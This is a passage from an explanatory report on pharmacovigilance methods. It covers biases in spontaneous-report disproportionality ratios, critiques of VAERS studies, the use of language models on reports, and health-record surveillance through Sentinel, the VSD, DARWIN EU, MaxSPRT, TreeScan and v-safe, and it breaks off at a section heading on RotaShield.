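Every factor appears once above the line and once below it, so all of them cancel. A database that misses 95 per cent of cases can therefore give the same ROR as a complete one, although with fewer reports the interval will be wider. When analysts pool all other drugs, as they usually do, heavily reported drugs carry more weight in the pool and the cancellation is no longer exact. But if doctors start to report every event for one drug more often, or one event more often for every drug, the ROR for that pair still does not change. (The PRR changes slightly. If reports of the event tripled for every drug in the worked example, the PRR would fall from 9.9 to 9.6.)

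The cancellation fails when the chance of a report depends on the combination of drug and event, for example when publicity links the two. If publicity tripled reports of the pair in the worked example from 20 to 60, the ROR would also triple, from 10.1 to 30.2, even though the risk had not changed.

Requiring a minimum number of reports does not protect against bias from publicity. *Signals of disproportionate reporting of events supposedly attributable to COVID-19 vaccines*, a Brazilian study of children and adolescents, claims to have reduced this bias by requiring at least three reports of each vaccine-event pair. That rule guards against chance, but publicity can easily turn one report into three, and a pair that already had 20 reports passes with or without publicity.

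Several known reporting patterns affect particular drug–event pairs. *Review of Statistical Methodologies for Detecting Drug–Drug Interactions Using Spontaneous Reporting Systems* describes a notoriety effect, in which reports of a harm increase after it attracts attention, and a ripple effect, in which reports about similar drugs also increase. It also describes the Weber effect, in which reports about a new drug rise for about two years and then decline. The Weber effect should distort the ROR less, provided it raises reports of all the drug's events by the same proportion.

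Miller and colleagues' estimates for VAERS show how large the distortion could be. Guillain-Barré cases were about 5.3 times as likely to reach VAERS after the four-strain human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine as after a seasonal flu vaccine, but anaphylaxis cases were only 1.8 times as likely. If reporting depended only on a vaccine factor and an event factor, these two figures would be the same. An ROR calculated from just these two vaccines and two events would be nearly three times too high for the HPV vaccine and Guillain-Barré syndrome. The estimates are rough, but an error of that size could push a harmless pair over the usual PRR threshold of 2.

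*HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting* (Alvarado, 2026) also describes proposed US payments for reporting vaccine injuries, and the same algebra applies to them. If payment doubled the number of reports of every kind for every vaccine, RORs within VAERS would stay the same. If doctors claimed payment mostly for injuries they had heard about in the news, the RORs for those injuries would rise.

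### Masking and the choice of comparison

A heavily reported product can hide a signal for another one, which analysts call masking. In the worked example, the event appears in 2 per cent of the drug's reports and about 0.2 per cent of the others. Suppose a second drug adds 10,000 reports, 2,000 of which mention the event. The event's share of the comparison reports rises to 2,200 in 109,000, or 2 per cent. The first drug's PRR therefore falls from 9.9 to 0.99, and its signal disappears even though its own reports have not changed.

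If an analyst knows which notorious drug is masking the signal, she can recover the signal by leaving that drug out of the comparison. Regression models that estimate the associations of many drugs at once can do this more systematically.

Adding many reports about other events has the opposite effect. Suppose that, instead of the notorious drug, a new product adds 400,000 reports, of which only 80 mention the event. The event's share of the comparison reports falls to 280 in 499,000, and the drug's PRR rises to about 36. Something similar happened in VAERS when COVID-19 vaccination produced millions of records of fevers, headaches and sore arms.

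The comparison can also mislead because different people take different drugs. Reports about cancer drugs will mention worsening cancer far more often than reports about hay-fever tablets, even if every cancer drug works, because the people taking them have cancer. *Comparative real-world safety profiles of selective β1-adrenergic receptor blockers*, a FAERS study of heart drugs, cautions that reports of suicidal behaviour may reflect patients' existing psychiatric illness, and that the patients in its three groups of reports differed in age, country and reason for treatment. Comparing only drugs for the same illness helps, but it can hide a harm that all those drugs share.

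### From a statistical signal to a judgement

After a drug-event pair crosses a threshold, someone has to read the reports. Suppose there are 20 reports of liver failure for the painkiller. Three are duplicates, and two describe abnormal blood tests in people whose livers were working. In four of the remaining 15, the patient had jaundice before taking the first tablet, and in another three the patient had taken an overdose of paracetamol. The eight cases left would be much stronger evidence against the painkiller if some patients recovered after stopping it and fell ill again when they restarted it.

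Ball, Talal and colleagues (2024), in *Trust but Verify*, describe a similar process at the FDA, where most of them work. Reviewers look at the timing, the patient's other medicines and illnesses, and other possible causes, most of which appear only in the written account. They also compare the cases with the drug's known pharmacology. A plausible mechanism strengthens the evidence that the drug caused the harm, but the lack of one may only mean that nobody has found it yet.

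Experts often disagree about whether a drug caused the event described in an individual report. In an FDA study that Ball and colleagues cite, all three assessors agreed on only 61 per cent of reports, even after researchers reduced the five possible answers to two, roughly "at least possible" and "unlikely or impossible to assess".

Review also depends on information that the first report may lack. VAERS staff request medical records only for serious reports, according to CDC's *About The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*, and they appear to have fallen behind even on those during the pandemic. The BMJ's *Is the US's Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System broken?* describes people who filed serious reports and heard from a reviewer months later or not at all. The public files contain only the initial reports, so outside researchers who use them don't see corrections or medical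 records obtained later.

If the cases still suggest harm after review, investigators usually turn to data with a denominator. The CDC says it follows up VAERS signals in the Vaccine Safety Datalink and other systems. For drugs, Izem and colleagues list reviews of published evidence, new epidemiological studies and randomised trials as ways to follow up a signal. If the harm outweighs the drug's benefits, the regulator may remove the drug from sale.

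Sometimes a handful of well-documented cases is enough to justify acting before such studies are finished. Suppose an illness normally strikes one person in a million each year, and a million people start taking a drug. Coincidence alone should produce about 0.08 cases in the following month, and the chance of three or more is about 1 in 11,000. Unreported cases would only make such a cluster larger, but duplicates and wrong diagnoses could create a false one, so the cases have to be well documented. Clots in the veins of the brain combined with low platelets were so unusual that six reports among nearly 7 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's (Janssen) COVID-19 vaccine were hard to dismiss, and US agencies paused the vaccine in April 2021.

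Detecting the harm from the cholesterol drug cerivastatin took more cases. Izem and colleagues describe 52 deaths from a severe breakdown of muscle that damages the kidneys, and 385 non-fatal cases among an estimated 700,000 American users. The risk appeared to be five to ten times that of other statins, and was higher at the full dose and in patients who also took gemfibrozil, another drug for blood fats. The manufacturer withdrew cerivastatin in August 2001. Both this calculation and the one for rare illnesses need an estimate of how many people used the product, which has to come from outside the reporting system.

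### Why neither counts nor ratios give incidence

Incidence is the number of new cases divided by the number of people at risk over some period, and a raw count of reports gives neither number.

The deaths reported to VAERS include people who died after vaccination by coincidence, but during the COVID-19 pandemic anti-vaccine groups cited the number as evidence that the vaccines were killing thousands of people, as The Scientist recounts. Roughly 1 in 100 American adults dies in an ordinary year, so if 200 million adults each receive a dose of a harmless vaccine, about 38,000 will die within a week by coincidence. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because people close to death are less likely to be vaccinated, but it would still be large. Health-care providers also had to report any death after a COVID-19 vaccination, whatever its cause, so comparing the count with that of an older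 vaccine would be unfair.

The count of death reports in VAERS also could not show that the vaccines were safe. Even if it had been lower than the number of deaths expected by coincidence, nobody would know how many deaths had gone unreported. An August 2022 survey cited by The Scientist found that only about one in four American adults understood the limits of these reports.

Officials can make a similar mistake. Mother Jones' *Health Department Will Mine Unverified Vaccine Injury Claims With New AI Tool* (2026) reports that Vinay Prasad, as head of the FDA centre that regulates vaccines, blamed COVID-19 vaccination for at least ten children's deaths without citing evidence. People had reported those deaths to VAERS, and FDA staff had reviewed them. A careful review can sometimes attribute a death to a vaccine, for example after an autopsy that rules out other causes. But outsiders cannot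 check that judgement unless the agency publishes the evidence.

The number of entries in the public VAERS files can rise without any new adverse event. Since May 2025, the files have included secondary reports, in which a different person describes a case already in VAERS. Someone comparing downloads from before and after that change could mistake the additional entries for additional injuries.

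Disproportionality ratios don't make up for the missing denominator. In the worked example, the PRR is 9.9 whether 10,000 people took the drug or 10 million. If the 20 reports included every case, the incidence would be 1 in 500 among 10,000 users and 1 in 500,000 among 10 million. A ratio also can't detect a drug that doubles the rate of every event, because each event would keep the same share of the drug's reports.

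### Two recent studies of VAERS

Su and colleagues searched 21 years of VAERS data for vaccines with disproportionate reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome. Twenty-six vaccines passed the required thresholds for all four measures, including 19 flu vaccines and both new vaccines against respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). Some of these signals agree with better evidence. For the RSV vaccines, other monitoring had already estimated about 7 to 9 additional cases per million doses.

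Yet the method missed the Janssen vaccine, which other monitoring had linked to the syndrome. The vaccine's ROR was 1.66, with an interval of 1.52 to 1.82, and it passed the thresholds for the ROR and the IC but not those for the PRR and the EBGM. Twinrix, a hepatitis vaccine with no confirmed link to the syndrome, passed all four. Requiring the measures to agree reduces false alarms from small numbers, but it can exclude a real harm and does not correct a bias that all the measures share.

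Su and colleagues are only partly right to blame dilution by the 7.89 million records about COVID-19 vaccines, which make up 81 per cent of the data. The many reports of fever and headache after the Janssen vaccine would lower its ROR. But the Pfizer and Moderna records are in the comparison group, and Guillain-Barré syndrome was less common in them than in the rest of the database. Including them would therefore raise the ROR for Janssen and for the flu vaccines.

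The figures have other problems:

- The 9.76 million "reports" are records of symptoms, taken from 2.26 million reports. A patient with the syndrome and nine other symptoms adds one record to the cases and nine to the non-cases, so vaccines whose reports list many symptoms get lower ratios.
- The paper shows the syndrome's share of records falling to 0.0023 per cent in 2021. But its yearly case counts appear to cover only the 26 vaccines with signals, none of which is a COVID-19 vaccine, while the yearly totals include the COVID-19 records. The narrow interval for Janssen implies more than 400 cases after that vaccine alone, compared with the 110 that the paper counts for all of 2021.
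- The ROR for shingles vaccines rose from 3.01 to 4.63 when the analysis left out reports from before November 2020, around the time the older live vaccine left the US market. Su and colleagues consider this consistent with a contribution from the newer vaccine. But the number of cases only changed from 55 to 54, so the increase came from removing other reports.

The timing of the cases is also poor evidence that the vaccines contributed, although they may have. Su and colleagues describe a peak between 8 and 30 days after vaccination, which would fit an immune reaction. But the 687 cases in that period are spread over 23 days, an average of 30 a day, compared with 53 a day for days 1 to 7 and 112 on the day of vaccination. The daily number therefore falls from the start, as one would expect if people were more likely to report an illness that began soon after vaccination.

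González Mariño (2026), in *Association of Guillain–Barré Syndrome With Nonavalent Human Papillomavirus Vaccine*, found no signal for the nine-strain HPV vaccine. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) was 0.79, based on 11 cases, with an interval of 0.44 to 1.44. The interval is wide and includes a reporting share 44 per cent higher than that of other vaccines.

The comparison group is a greater concern. González Mariño describes the data as serious events among Americans aged 6 to 29, but the table contains 1.84 million reports. Su and colleagues found only 2.26 million eligible reports over a much longer period, even though they included foreign reports and all ages and degrees of severity. The comparison group therefore almost certainly includes older people and minor events. Older people get the syndrome more often, so including them would lower the PRR for the HPV vaccine, while extra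 reports of minor events among the other vaccines would raise it. The result is hard to interpret even as a comparison of reports. González Mariño correctly warns that finding no signal is not evidence that there is no risk, but also takes the result to suggest a favourable safety profile.

### Language models that read reports

Much of the information a reviewer needs is in free text, so regulators have long tried to automate reading it. Ball and colleagues describe a decade of such work at the FDA. Early programs, many using hand-written rules, extracted symptoms, products and dates from VAERS reports, with anaphylaxis and Guillain-Barré syndrome as test cases. Later ones used machine learning to predict whether a drug had caused the event, or which reports would be useful to a reviewer.

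Reviewers accepted software that finds duplicates because they could quickly check each suggested match. They did not accept the software that judged causes, which gave too little explanation and could not take account of what the reviewer knew from other sources. Ball and colleagues say its predictions still needed expert review. They think that even with large language models, there is still a need for a clearer account of how experts reach these judgements. It is also hard to measure a model's accuracy against experts who all agree on only 61 per cent of reports.

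Coding symptoms is easier, but even small error rates matter when the event is rare. Suppose a language model reads the 100,000 reports in the worked example, finds all 220 that mention the event and wrongly adds the event to 0.2 per cent of each drug's reports. That gives about 200 false cases, almost as many as the real ones. The drug's count rises from 20 to 22 and the count for all other drugs from 200 to 398, so the PRR falls from 9.9 to 5.5. A model could code 99.8 per cent of reports correctly and still nearly halve the strength of a real signal. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, so a regulator needs to know the error rate for each kind of event.

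The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has been developing a language model for VAERS since December 2023. HHS's *LLM-Assisted VAERS Analyses*, an earlier inventory entry, describes a tool that would answer reviewers' questions about the reports, and gives no accuracy figures. According to Mother Jones, the inventory for 2025 describes a more ambitious use of the tool, which would look for patterns in the reports and generate hypotheses about harms from vaccines. HHS had not deployed the tool when it published that inventory in early 2026. The plan announced in October includes an updated monitoring system, according to Alvarado, but it is unclear whether the tool will be part of it.

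A reviewer can check an answer about existing reports by reading them, but a new hypothesis takes much more work to check, and a model can produce hypotheses faster than people can investigate them. Jesse Goodman, an infectious-disease physician at Georgetown University quoted by Mother Jones, thinks such a tool could detect unknown harms but expects many false alerts that skilled people would have to follow up. He also points to the deep staffing cuts at the CDC. This is a serious problem because reviewers were struggling with the volume of reports before any model added leads, according to the BMJ.

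Language models can still save reviewers time by sorting reports, extracting dates and finding duplicates, but they cannot recover cases that nobody reported. In the earlier invented example of under-reporting, a model that made every poor report usable could raise the share of harms with a usable report only from about 4 to 4.5 per cent.

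## Searching health records for harm

Health-record surveillance can find harms that nobody suspected. The records include people who received the product and stayed well, so they supply the denominator that spontaneous reports lack. They can also cover far more people than a trial. Morris (2025), in *The Complementary Components of the U.S. Vaccine Safety Monitoring System*, calculates that a vaccine trial would need more than 250,000 people in each group to detect a doubling in the rate of a harm that normally affects 1 person in 10,000.

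### Sentinel, the Vaccine Safety Datalink and DARWIN EU

The FDA built the Sentinel System after a 2007 law required it to set up active surveillance of medicines. Most of the system's data are insurance claims, which list diagnoses, procedures and filled prescriptions. In April 2024 the database held 1.3 billion person-years of data under 371 million patient identifiers, according to the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025). Each identifier had an average of only three and a half years of data, partly because Americans often change insurers. The Sentinel Initiative (2024) counted 13 data partners and about 128.7 million active members, but 69 million members enrolled in 2023, so the population with recent data may be smaller than 128.7 million.

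The partner insurers and health systems keep their own records. Each partner converts its files to a common format and runs more than 900 quality checks. When the FDA has a question, staff at the Operations Center enter the drug, the diagnoses and the time limits into a standard program and send it to the partners. Each partner runs the program on its own computers and returns only summary results, such as the number of users and cases in each age group. The Center then combines the results for the FDA.

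The CDC's Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD) works in a similar way but covers only vaccines. It began in 1990 and uses records from health-care organisations that serve roughly 15 million people, less than 5 per cent of the US population. The records include each person's vaccines, the dates they received them, and later diagnoses from clinics, emergency departments and hospitals. The VSD is much smaller than Sentinel, but its sites update some of their files every week. It is also much less well known than VAERS. Morris shows that Google searches for VAERS rose nearly a hundredfold after COVID-19 vaccination began, while searches for the VSD stayed relatively low.

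The European Medicines Agency set up DARWIN EU, the Data Analysis and Real World Interrogation Network, in 2022. By 2025 it had about 30 data partners in 16 countries, with records on some 180 million people. A coordination centre in Rotterdam writes the analysis program, and the partners run it and return totals. European doctors record diagnoses in several coding systems, so the partners translate their codes into a shared vocabulary. This lets one program run everywhere, but the translation can lose some detail, which is why Sentinel keeps the original codes. Partners in DARWIN EU also commonly withhold very small counts to protect privacy, which is a problem when the harm is rare.

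| System | Population | Main records | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | About 128.7 million active members | Insurance claims, with linked medical records for some people | Often months, but shorter for some partners |
| VSD | Roughly 15 million | Vaccinations and diagnoses from health-care organisations | About a week for the newest files, which are incomplete |
| DARWIN EU | Roughly 180 million | Records from family doctors and hospitals, claims and disease registries | Varies by partner, often months |

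All three were in use in 2025, but political disputes have affected the American systems. Kennedy, the health secretary, wants a new CDC division for vaccine injuries and an automated system to track them, according to KFF's *How Does the Federal Government Monitor Vaccine Safety?*. The measures The Straits Times listed in October 2026 include a new clinic for people who report problems after vaccination, but no change to the VSD.

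The FDA has also withheld results. Reason's *Trump's Health Bureaucrats Are Undermining Confidence in Vaccines* (2026), an opinion article, cites a New York Times report that the agency blocked journal publication of several vaccine-safety studies it had supported. One had looked for 14 possible harms of COVID-19 vaccines among 7.5 million older people on Medicare, the federal insurance programme, and its preprint reported no new signals. Outsiders can't repeat a study of private medical records without access to similar data, so they depend more on the agency to publish its findings than they do with VAERS reports, which anyone can download and recount. Sentinel has a better record of publishing, having posted results from 221 analyses between 2022 and 2024, along with much of the code.

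### Setting up an analysis

Suppose the FDA wants to know whether a new hay-fever tablet disturbs the heartbeat. An analyst first has to define exposure. She might count a person as exposed from the day he fills his first prescription, provided he had none in the previous year. Without that condition, many users would have already taken the tablet without trouble, and including them could hide a harm that usually appears in the first month. A filled prescription doesn't prove that the patient took the tablets.

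Next she defines the outcome, perhaps a hospital admission with an abnormal heart rhythm as the main diagnosis. If she also counts every clinic visit where a doctor recorded "palpitations", she will find more real cases, but also many people with healthy hearts.

She also has to choose a risk window, the period after exposure in which the harm could plausibly appear. Suppose the tablet causes 10 extra admissions, all in the first week, and users would normally have 2 admissions a week. With a one-week window she finds 12 admissions instead of 2, six times the expected number. With a ten-week window she finds 30 instead of 20, only one and a half times as many. If the window is too short, she can miss the harm altogether.

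An investigator should choose the time window and the diagnoses to count before she sees the results. Otherwise she could try several combinations and keep the one that gives the most striking answer.

### Choosing a comparison

The analyst now needs to estimate how many admissions the users would have had without the tablet. She has four main options, and each leaves some bias.

| Comparison | Bias it removes or reduces | Bias it leaves |
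|---|---|---|
| People who did not take the product, over the same period | Changes over time, such as seasons or new diagnostic codes | Differences in health and in how often people see a doctor |
| Users of another drug for the same illness | Differences caused by having the illness | Doctors' reasons for choosing one drug over the other |
| Rates from earlier years | Few, unless the analyst matches age, sex and season | Changes in the population, medical care and coding |
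| The same person at another time | Lasting traits, such as sex, genes and chronic disease | Anything that changes, such as age, season or a brief infection |

Of the possible comparison groups, unexposed people are often the least similar to the exposed. Someone who gets a flu vaccine was well enough to visit a clinic that day and may look after his health in other ways. If he has fewer heart attacks than his unvaccinated neighbour, the vaccine may have had nothing to do with it. But vaccinated people may also see doctors more often, which makes them more likely to have a minor illness diagnosed and can make a harmless vaccine look risky.

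Users of a similar drug are usually a fairer comparison because they have the same illness and have also seen a doctor. But if doctors give the newer drug to patients who did badly on the older one, the newer drug's users will be sicker from the start. Comparing two drugs also hides any harm they share, as it does with reports. The FDA therefore compared alosetron, a bowel drug that can reduce the colon's blood supply, with eluxadoline, which has no known link to that harm.

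Comparing against earlier diagnosis rates is quick because analysts can calculate those rates before the product goes on sale. It is also useful when few unvaccinated people remain for comparison. But it can mislead when medical care changes. Americans saw doctors much less early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and the Sentinel Operations Center found the largest disruption between March and July 2020. An analyst who used those months as a baseline would expect too few diagnoses in an ordinary year, and a harmless drug could then appear to cause the extra ones.

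In a self-controlled comparison, the analyst counts cases in the same people during two periods. Suppose 28 users were admitted to hospital, 20 in the 30 days after starting the tablet and 8 in a 30-day period two months later, when they had stopped. If the tablet had no effect and nothing else had changed, each admission would be equally likely to fall in either period, and 20 or more would fall in the first by chance about 1.8 per cent of the time. Smoking can't explain the difference if people smoked as much in both periods. The pollen season might explain it if hay fever strains the heart and the season had ended by the second period. The method also works badly for illnesses that develop slowly, such as cancer, because there is no clear period in which to count cases.

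The VSD has used a variation on this for COVID-19 vaccines. Its analysts compared people in the first three weeks after a dose with others who, on the same date, were in their fourth to sixth week. Both groups had chosen vaccination and faced the same season and wave of infection. The comparison would miss a harm that was equally common in both periods.

### Adjusting for differences

Suppose the analyst compares the new hay-fever tablet with an older one, and that doctors have given the new tablet to more people with heart disease.

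| | New tablet: users | New tablet: admissions | Older tablet: users | Older tablet: admissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With heart disease | 10,000 | 40 | 5,000 | 20 |
| Without heart disease | 40,000 | 16 | 45,000 | 18 |
| Total | 50,000 | 56 | 50,000 | 38 |

Users of the new tablet had 47 per cent more admissions overall. But the admission rate was the same for both tablets among people with heart disease (40 per 10,000) and among people without it (4 per 10,000). The new tablet looked worse only because a larger share of its users had heart disease.

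Real patients differ in dozens of ways, and an analyst can't make a separate row for every combination. She can instead estimate each person's propensity score, which is the probability that someone with the same recorded age, illnesses and other medicines would receive the new tablet rather than the older one. She then compares people with similar scores, or gives more weight to people who received whichever tablet their records made less likely. Sentinel's analysts used propensity scores for such comparisons 32 times between 2022 and 2024, and weighting 13 times.

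Propensity scores can balance only what the records contain. If doctors avoid the new tablet for heavy smokers but rarely record smoking, the two groups can have identical scores and still differ in how many smoke. Adding more patients won't correct this, and will narrow the confidence interval around the wrong answer.

### Checking the data every week

If analysts waited two years for a complete study of a new vaccine, millions of people could receive it before anyone discovered a harm. VSD analysts therefore began checking some new vaccines weekly in the mid-2000s. But each check is another chance for a coincidence to look like a harm. If an analyst applies a standard two-sided test at the 5 per cent level after each of five equal batches of data, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14 per cent. After 20 batches it is about 25 per cent, and if she never stops testing, a false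 alarm is eventually certain.

Martin Kulldorff and colleagues developed the maximised sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT) for this problem. Let μ be the number of cases expected so far if the vaccine is harmless, and c the number observed. For rare events, both the harmless and the harmful case follow a Poisson distribution, so the probability of seeing c cases when the average is μ is e^(−μ)μᶜ/c!. The average that best fits the data is c itself. The test divides the probability of the data under that best-fitting average by their probability under μ. The factorials cancel, and the natural logarithm of what remains is the log-likelihood ratio:

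LLR = c·ln(c/μ) − (c − μ), for c > μ

If c is no greater than μ, the LLR is zero, because the test looks only for an increase. Suppose analysts expect 5 seizures among vaccinated children so far and observe 12:

LLR = 12 × ln(12/5) − (12 − 5) ≈ 10.51 − 7 ≈ 3.51

Before surveillance begins, the analysts decide how long it may last, measured in expected cases. They then choose a critical value that the LLR would have only a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching if the vaccine were harmless, however often they looked. The published critical value is about 3.47 for surveillance that ends at 10 expected cases and about 3.63 for surveillance that ends at 20, so 12 seizures are a signal under the shorter plan but not the longer one. The longer plan requires stronger evidence at each look because it allows more opportunities for a false signal.

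A conventional test, with a single look planned in advance, would have made the result look more conclusive, because 12 or more cases when 5 are expected would occur by chance only about once in 180 times. But under the longer plan, the analysts wouldn't have long to wait if the harm were real. If a thirteenth seizure occurred by the time they expected 5.5, the LLR would be 3.68 and the test would signal.

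MaxSPRT's main weakness in practice is that it assumes the expected number is right. If the historical rate was a little too low and the analysts should have expected 6 seizures instead of 5, the LLR falls to 2.32, well below both critical values. The test can control false alarms caused by repeated looks, but not those caused by a bad comparison. Other versions of the test handle self-controlled designs, which avoid historical rates, and historical rates based on too few cases to be reliable.

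Sentinel's standard tools can now repeat an analysis as new data arrive, and its staff have demonstrated this with COVID-19 treatments. But repeating an analysis often is of limited use if the latest claims take months to arrive.

### Searching many diagnoses at once

Tree-based scanning lets an analyst search thousands of diagnoses for harm without choosing one in advance. Diagnostic codes are arranged as a tree, which branches from heart disease in general to abnormal rhythms and then to particular kinds of abnormal rhythm. The program compares observed and expected cases at every branch, so it can find a harm whether doctors record it under one code or several related ones.

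Suppose a drug doubles the cases under each of four related codes, from 3 to 6. The LLR for each code is only 1.16. If the program combines the four codes at the branch above them, it counts 24 cases where 12 were expected, and the LLR rises to 4.64.

The largest LLR among thousands of branches will often be high by chance. The program therefore simulates perhaps 9,999 sets of data in which the drug has no effect and records the largest LLR in each. If 99 of the simulated values are at least as high as the real one, the real result is among the top 100 of 10,000, which gives a p-value of 0.01. The p-value accounts for the number of diagnoses tested, but not for bias in the comparisons.

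The FDA tested the method on three drugs in 2022 with software called TreeScan. It chose only drugs with at least 25,000 new users and left out cancers and harms in pregnancy. For semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and weight loss, TreeScan flagged nausea, vomiting and constipation, which were known side effects. It also flagged obesity and sleep apnoea, which are common among people who take the drug. For erenumab, which prevents migraine, the alerts included headache, abnormal brain scans and COVID-19. Reviewers looked at patients' histories for another erenumab alert, for a group of disorders of the brain's blood vessels, and thought the drug was an unlikely cause.

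The FDA then made the method part of its routine work. By the end of 2024, alerts from two analyses had led the FDA to open formal inquiries, both of which it closed at the preliminary stage. The Sentinel Operations Center notes that the results mostly agree with earlier trial findings. This is some evidence that the program can find real effects, but the FDA had not yet used it to confirm a previously unknown harm. The FDA had used the method on only a handful of drugs, so it is too early to say how useful it will be.

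### Measuring false alarms with negative controls

Analysts can check a method for bias with negative controls, which are pairs of products and outcomes with no plausible causal link, such as a flu vaccine and an ingrown toenail. An unbiased method should find a statistically significant association in about 5 per cent of these pairs. If it finds one in 40 per cent, chance alone doesn't explain the results, and the same problem probably affects the outcomes the analyst cares about.

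She can also use the controls to correct a result, which is known as empirical calibration. Suppose a study finds that a vaccine raises the rate of seizures by half, a ratio of 1.5, and the standard error of its logarithm is 0.15. The usual p-value is about 0.007. But the negative controls, whose true ratio should be 1, average 1.2, and the logarithms of their biases have a standard deviation of 0.20. The analyst subtracts the average bias and adds the spread to the uncertainty:

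z = [ln(1.5) − ln(1.2)] / √(0.15² + 0.20²) = 0.223/0.25 ≈ 0.89

The p-value is now about 0.37, so the result could easily reflect the kind of bias that the controls revealed.

Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics (OHDSI), an international research network that uses the same data format as DARWIN EU, has run large tests of this kind. A team led by Xintong Li (2021) tested the method of comparing with historical rates, using vaccines already in use, negative controls and artificial harms that multiplied the true rate by 1.5 to 4. In most analyses, 20 to 100 per cent of the negative controls set off false alarms. In the large databases, the method missed only 0 to 20 per cent of the artificial harms. Adjusting for age and sex reduced the false alarms but left many.

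Martijn Schuemie and other OHDSI researchers (2022) compared several designs in four American databases. Most produced false alarms far more often than the nominal 5 per cent. Comparisons of vaccinated and unvaccinated people could be biased in either direction, depending on the day researchers chose to start follow-up for the unvaccinated, who had no vaccination date. Calibration brought the false-alarm rate close to 5 per cent for many designs, but it also caused the tests to miss more real effects. After calibration, self-controlled designs detected small effects soonest, while historical comparisons still worked well for large ones.

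In a separate study of the 2009 pandemic flu vaccine, Schuemie's group combined calibration with MaxSPRT. Correcting for bias changed the results more than correcting for repeated looks. An agency that uses MaxSPRT without negative controls may therefore be correcting the smaller source of error while leaving the larger one, bias, uncorrected.

Calibration is reliable only if the negative controls are subject to roughly the same biases as the harm under study. Using ingrown toenails as a control may show that vaccinated people see doctors more often, but it is less likely to show that doctors avoid vaccinating people who have just had a seizure.

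### What health records miss

Insurance claims omit harms that never reach a doctor and harms that a doctor discusses but doesn't code. If a man mentions feeling low after starting a drug and his doctor bills the visit as a blood-pressure check, an analyst searching the claims won't find his case. Spontaneous reporting can catch it if he connects his mood to the drug.

Wrong codes cause a different problem, because they can make a drug's harm look smaller even when coders make the same number of mistakes in both groups. Suppose a drug doubles the number of liver injuries, from 10 to 20 in groups of equal size, and coders wrongly record another 10 in each group. The analyst then counts 20 injuries without the drug and 30 with it, so the doubling looks like a 50% increase.

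Even a huge database can contain too few users of a drug for a study. Between 2022 and 2024 the FDA had plans to monitor 12 newly approved drugs in Sentinel, and for seven of them it was still tracking use to see whether a study would be feasible. A drug for a rare disease may never have enough users. Slow harms are also hard to detect, because patients change insurers before the harms appear. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Pharmacovigilance for Neuropsychiatric Therapies*, however, counts longer follow-up among Sentinel's advantages, which is fair in comparison with spontaneous reports.

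### How often Sentinel cannot answer the question

Before the FDA can require a company to study a serious risk, it must decide whether spontaneous reports and Sentinel's routine data and tools would be enough. Those routine tools are called Active Risk Identification and Analysis (ARIA). These decisions are unusually good evidence of what claims data can and cannot do.

Between 2016 and 2021 the FDA judged ARIA insufficient for 197 of 330 safety concerns, or 59.7 per cent, according to a presentation by the Sentinel System (2024). Maro, Nguyen and colleagues report in *Six Years of FDA's Postmarket Active Risk Identification and Analysis System (ARIA)* that the FDA used ARIA to evaluate the other 133 and had closed 54 of those evaluations by the end of that period. From 2022 to 2024 the FDA found ARIA insufficient for another 134 concerns.

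Of the 134 recent concerns, 125 arose before approval and 9 afterwards. The FDA usually records that ARIA is insufficient when it is about to require a company study, and it imposes most such requirements at approval. These figures therefore don't mean that Sentinel fails on three questions out of five once a drug is in use.

The Sentinel Operations Center lists the reasons for the recent decisions but leaves out concerns about unexpected harms in pregnancy. A single concern could have several reasons.

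| Why ARIA was insufficient, 2022–2024 | Safety concerns |
|---|---|
| Too little structured clinical data, such as laboratory results | 60 |
| Codes could not identify the condition or other clinical details well enough | 43 |
| Nobody had validated a way to identify them from codes | 25 |
| The study needed information from doctors' notes | 25 |
| Patients' records covered too short a period | 25 |
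| The study needed a link to another source of data | 21 |
| Records did not show medicines bought without a prescription | 9 |
| Too few people | 3 |

Only three concerns failed because there were too few people. More often the records lacked the right information, so adding claims from another 50 million people would not help much. The FDA can also set a high standard. Researchers had a method of searching claims for progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy, a rare brain infection, and 90 per cent of the cases it flagged were real. The FDA still wanted medical charts or a method developed in patients with multiple sclerosis, the group in question. A method that isn't precise enough for that decision might be adequate for a first warning.

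To fill the gaps, Sentinel has linked claims to medical records for more than 25 million people. The records include laboratory results and, for some patients, doctors' notes. The linked group is much smaller than the main database, and software doesn't always interpret notes accurately. On a scale where 1 means finding every case with no false alarms, a language-processing model in one project scored about 0.77 for suicide attempts but only 0.31 for sleep-related behaviours such as sleepwalking.

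When Sentinel can answer a question, the answer is often reassuring. The FDA advanced 86 studies through the system between 2022 and 2024. They contributed to four label changes and one withdrawal. In 17, the agency decided that no action was needed, a conclusion that spontaneous reports rarely allow.

### Asking people directly: v-safe

The CDC created v-safe in December 2020 to ask people who had received a COVID-19 vaccine how they felt. Participants signed up on their phones and answered short surveys, daily for the first week and less often after that. The CDC later extended it to RSV vaccines. V-safe falls between spontaneous reporting and health-record surveillance. Participants describe their own symptoms, as they would in a spontaneous report, but they don't have to suspect that the vaccine caused a symptom or decide whether it is worth reporting. The CDC knows how many people answered,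 so it can calculate what share of them reported each symptom.

About 7.9 million people took part in v-safe in its first six months. Among those who answered after a second dose of an mRNA vaccine, about 71 per cent reported a reaction such as tiredness or headache, and fewer than 1 per cent sought medical care. VAERS and insurance claims most often miss such common, mild reactions. When a participant sought care, CDC staff could telephone and encourage a VAERS report, so v-safe also improved spontaneous reporting.

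Participants in v-safe were volunteers with smartphones, who may have differed from other vaccinated people. Some stopped answering, and people in intensive care were unlikely to fill in a survey. Even several million participants are too few to study a harm that affects one person in a million. V-safe also had no unvaccinated group. In the placebo groups of COVID-19 vaccine trials, roughly a third of people reported reactions such as headache and tiredness, so the vaccine did not cause all of the symptoms v-safe recorded.

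## What each method found when both looked at the same harm

For a few products, spontaneous reports and health records covered the same harm, so we can see which found it first and which was right.

### Bowel obstruction after RotaShield

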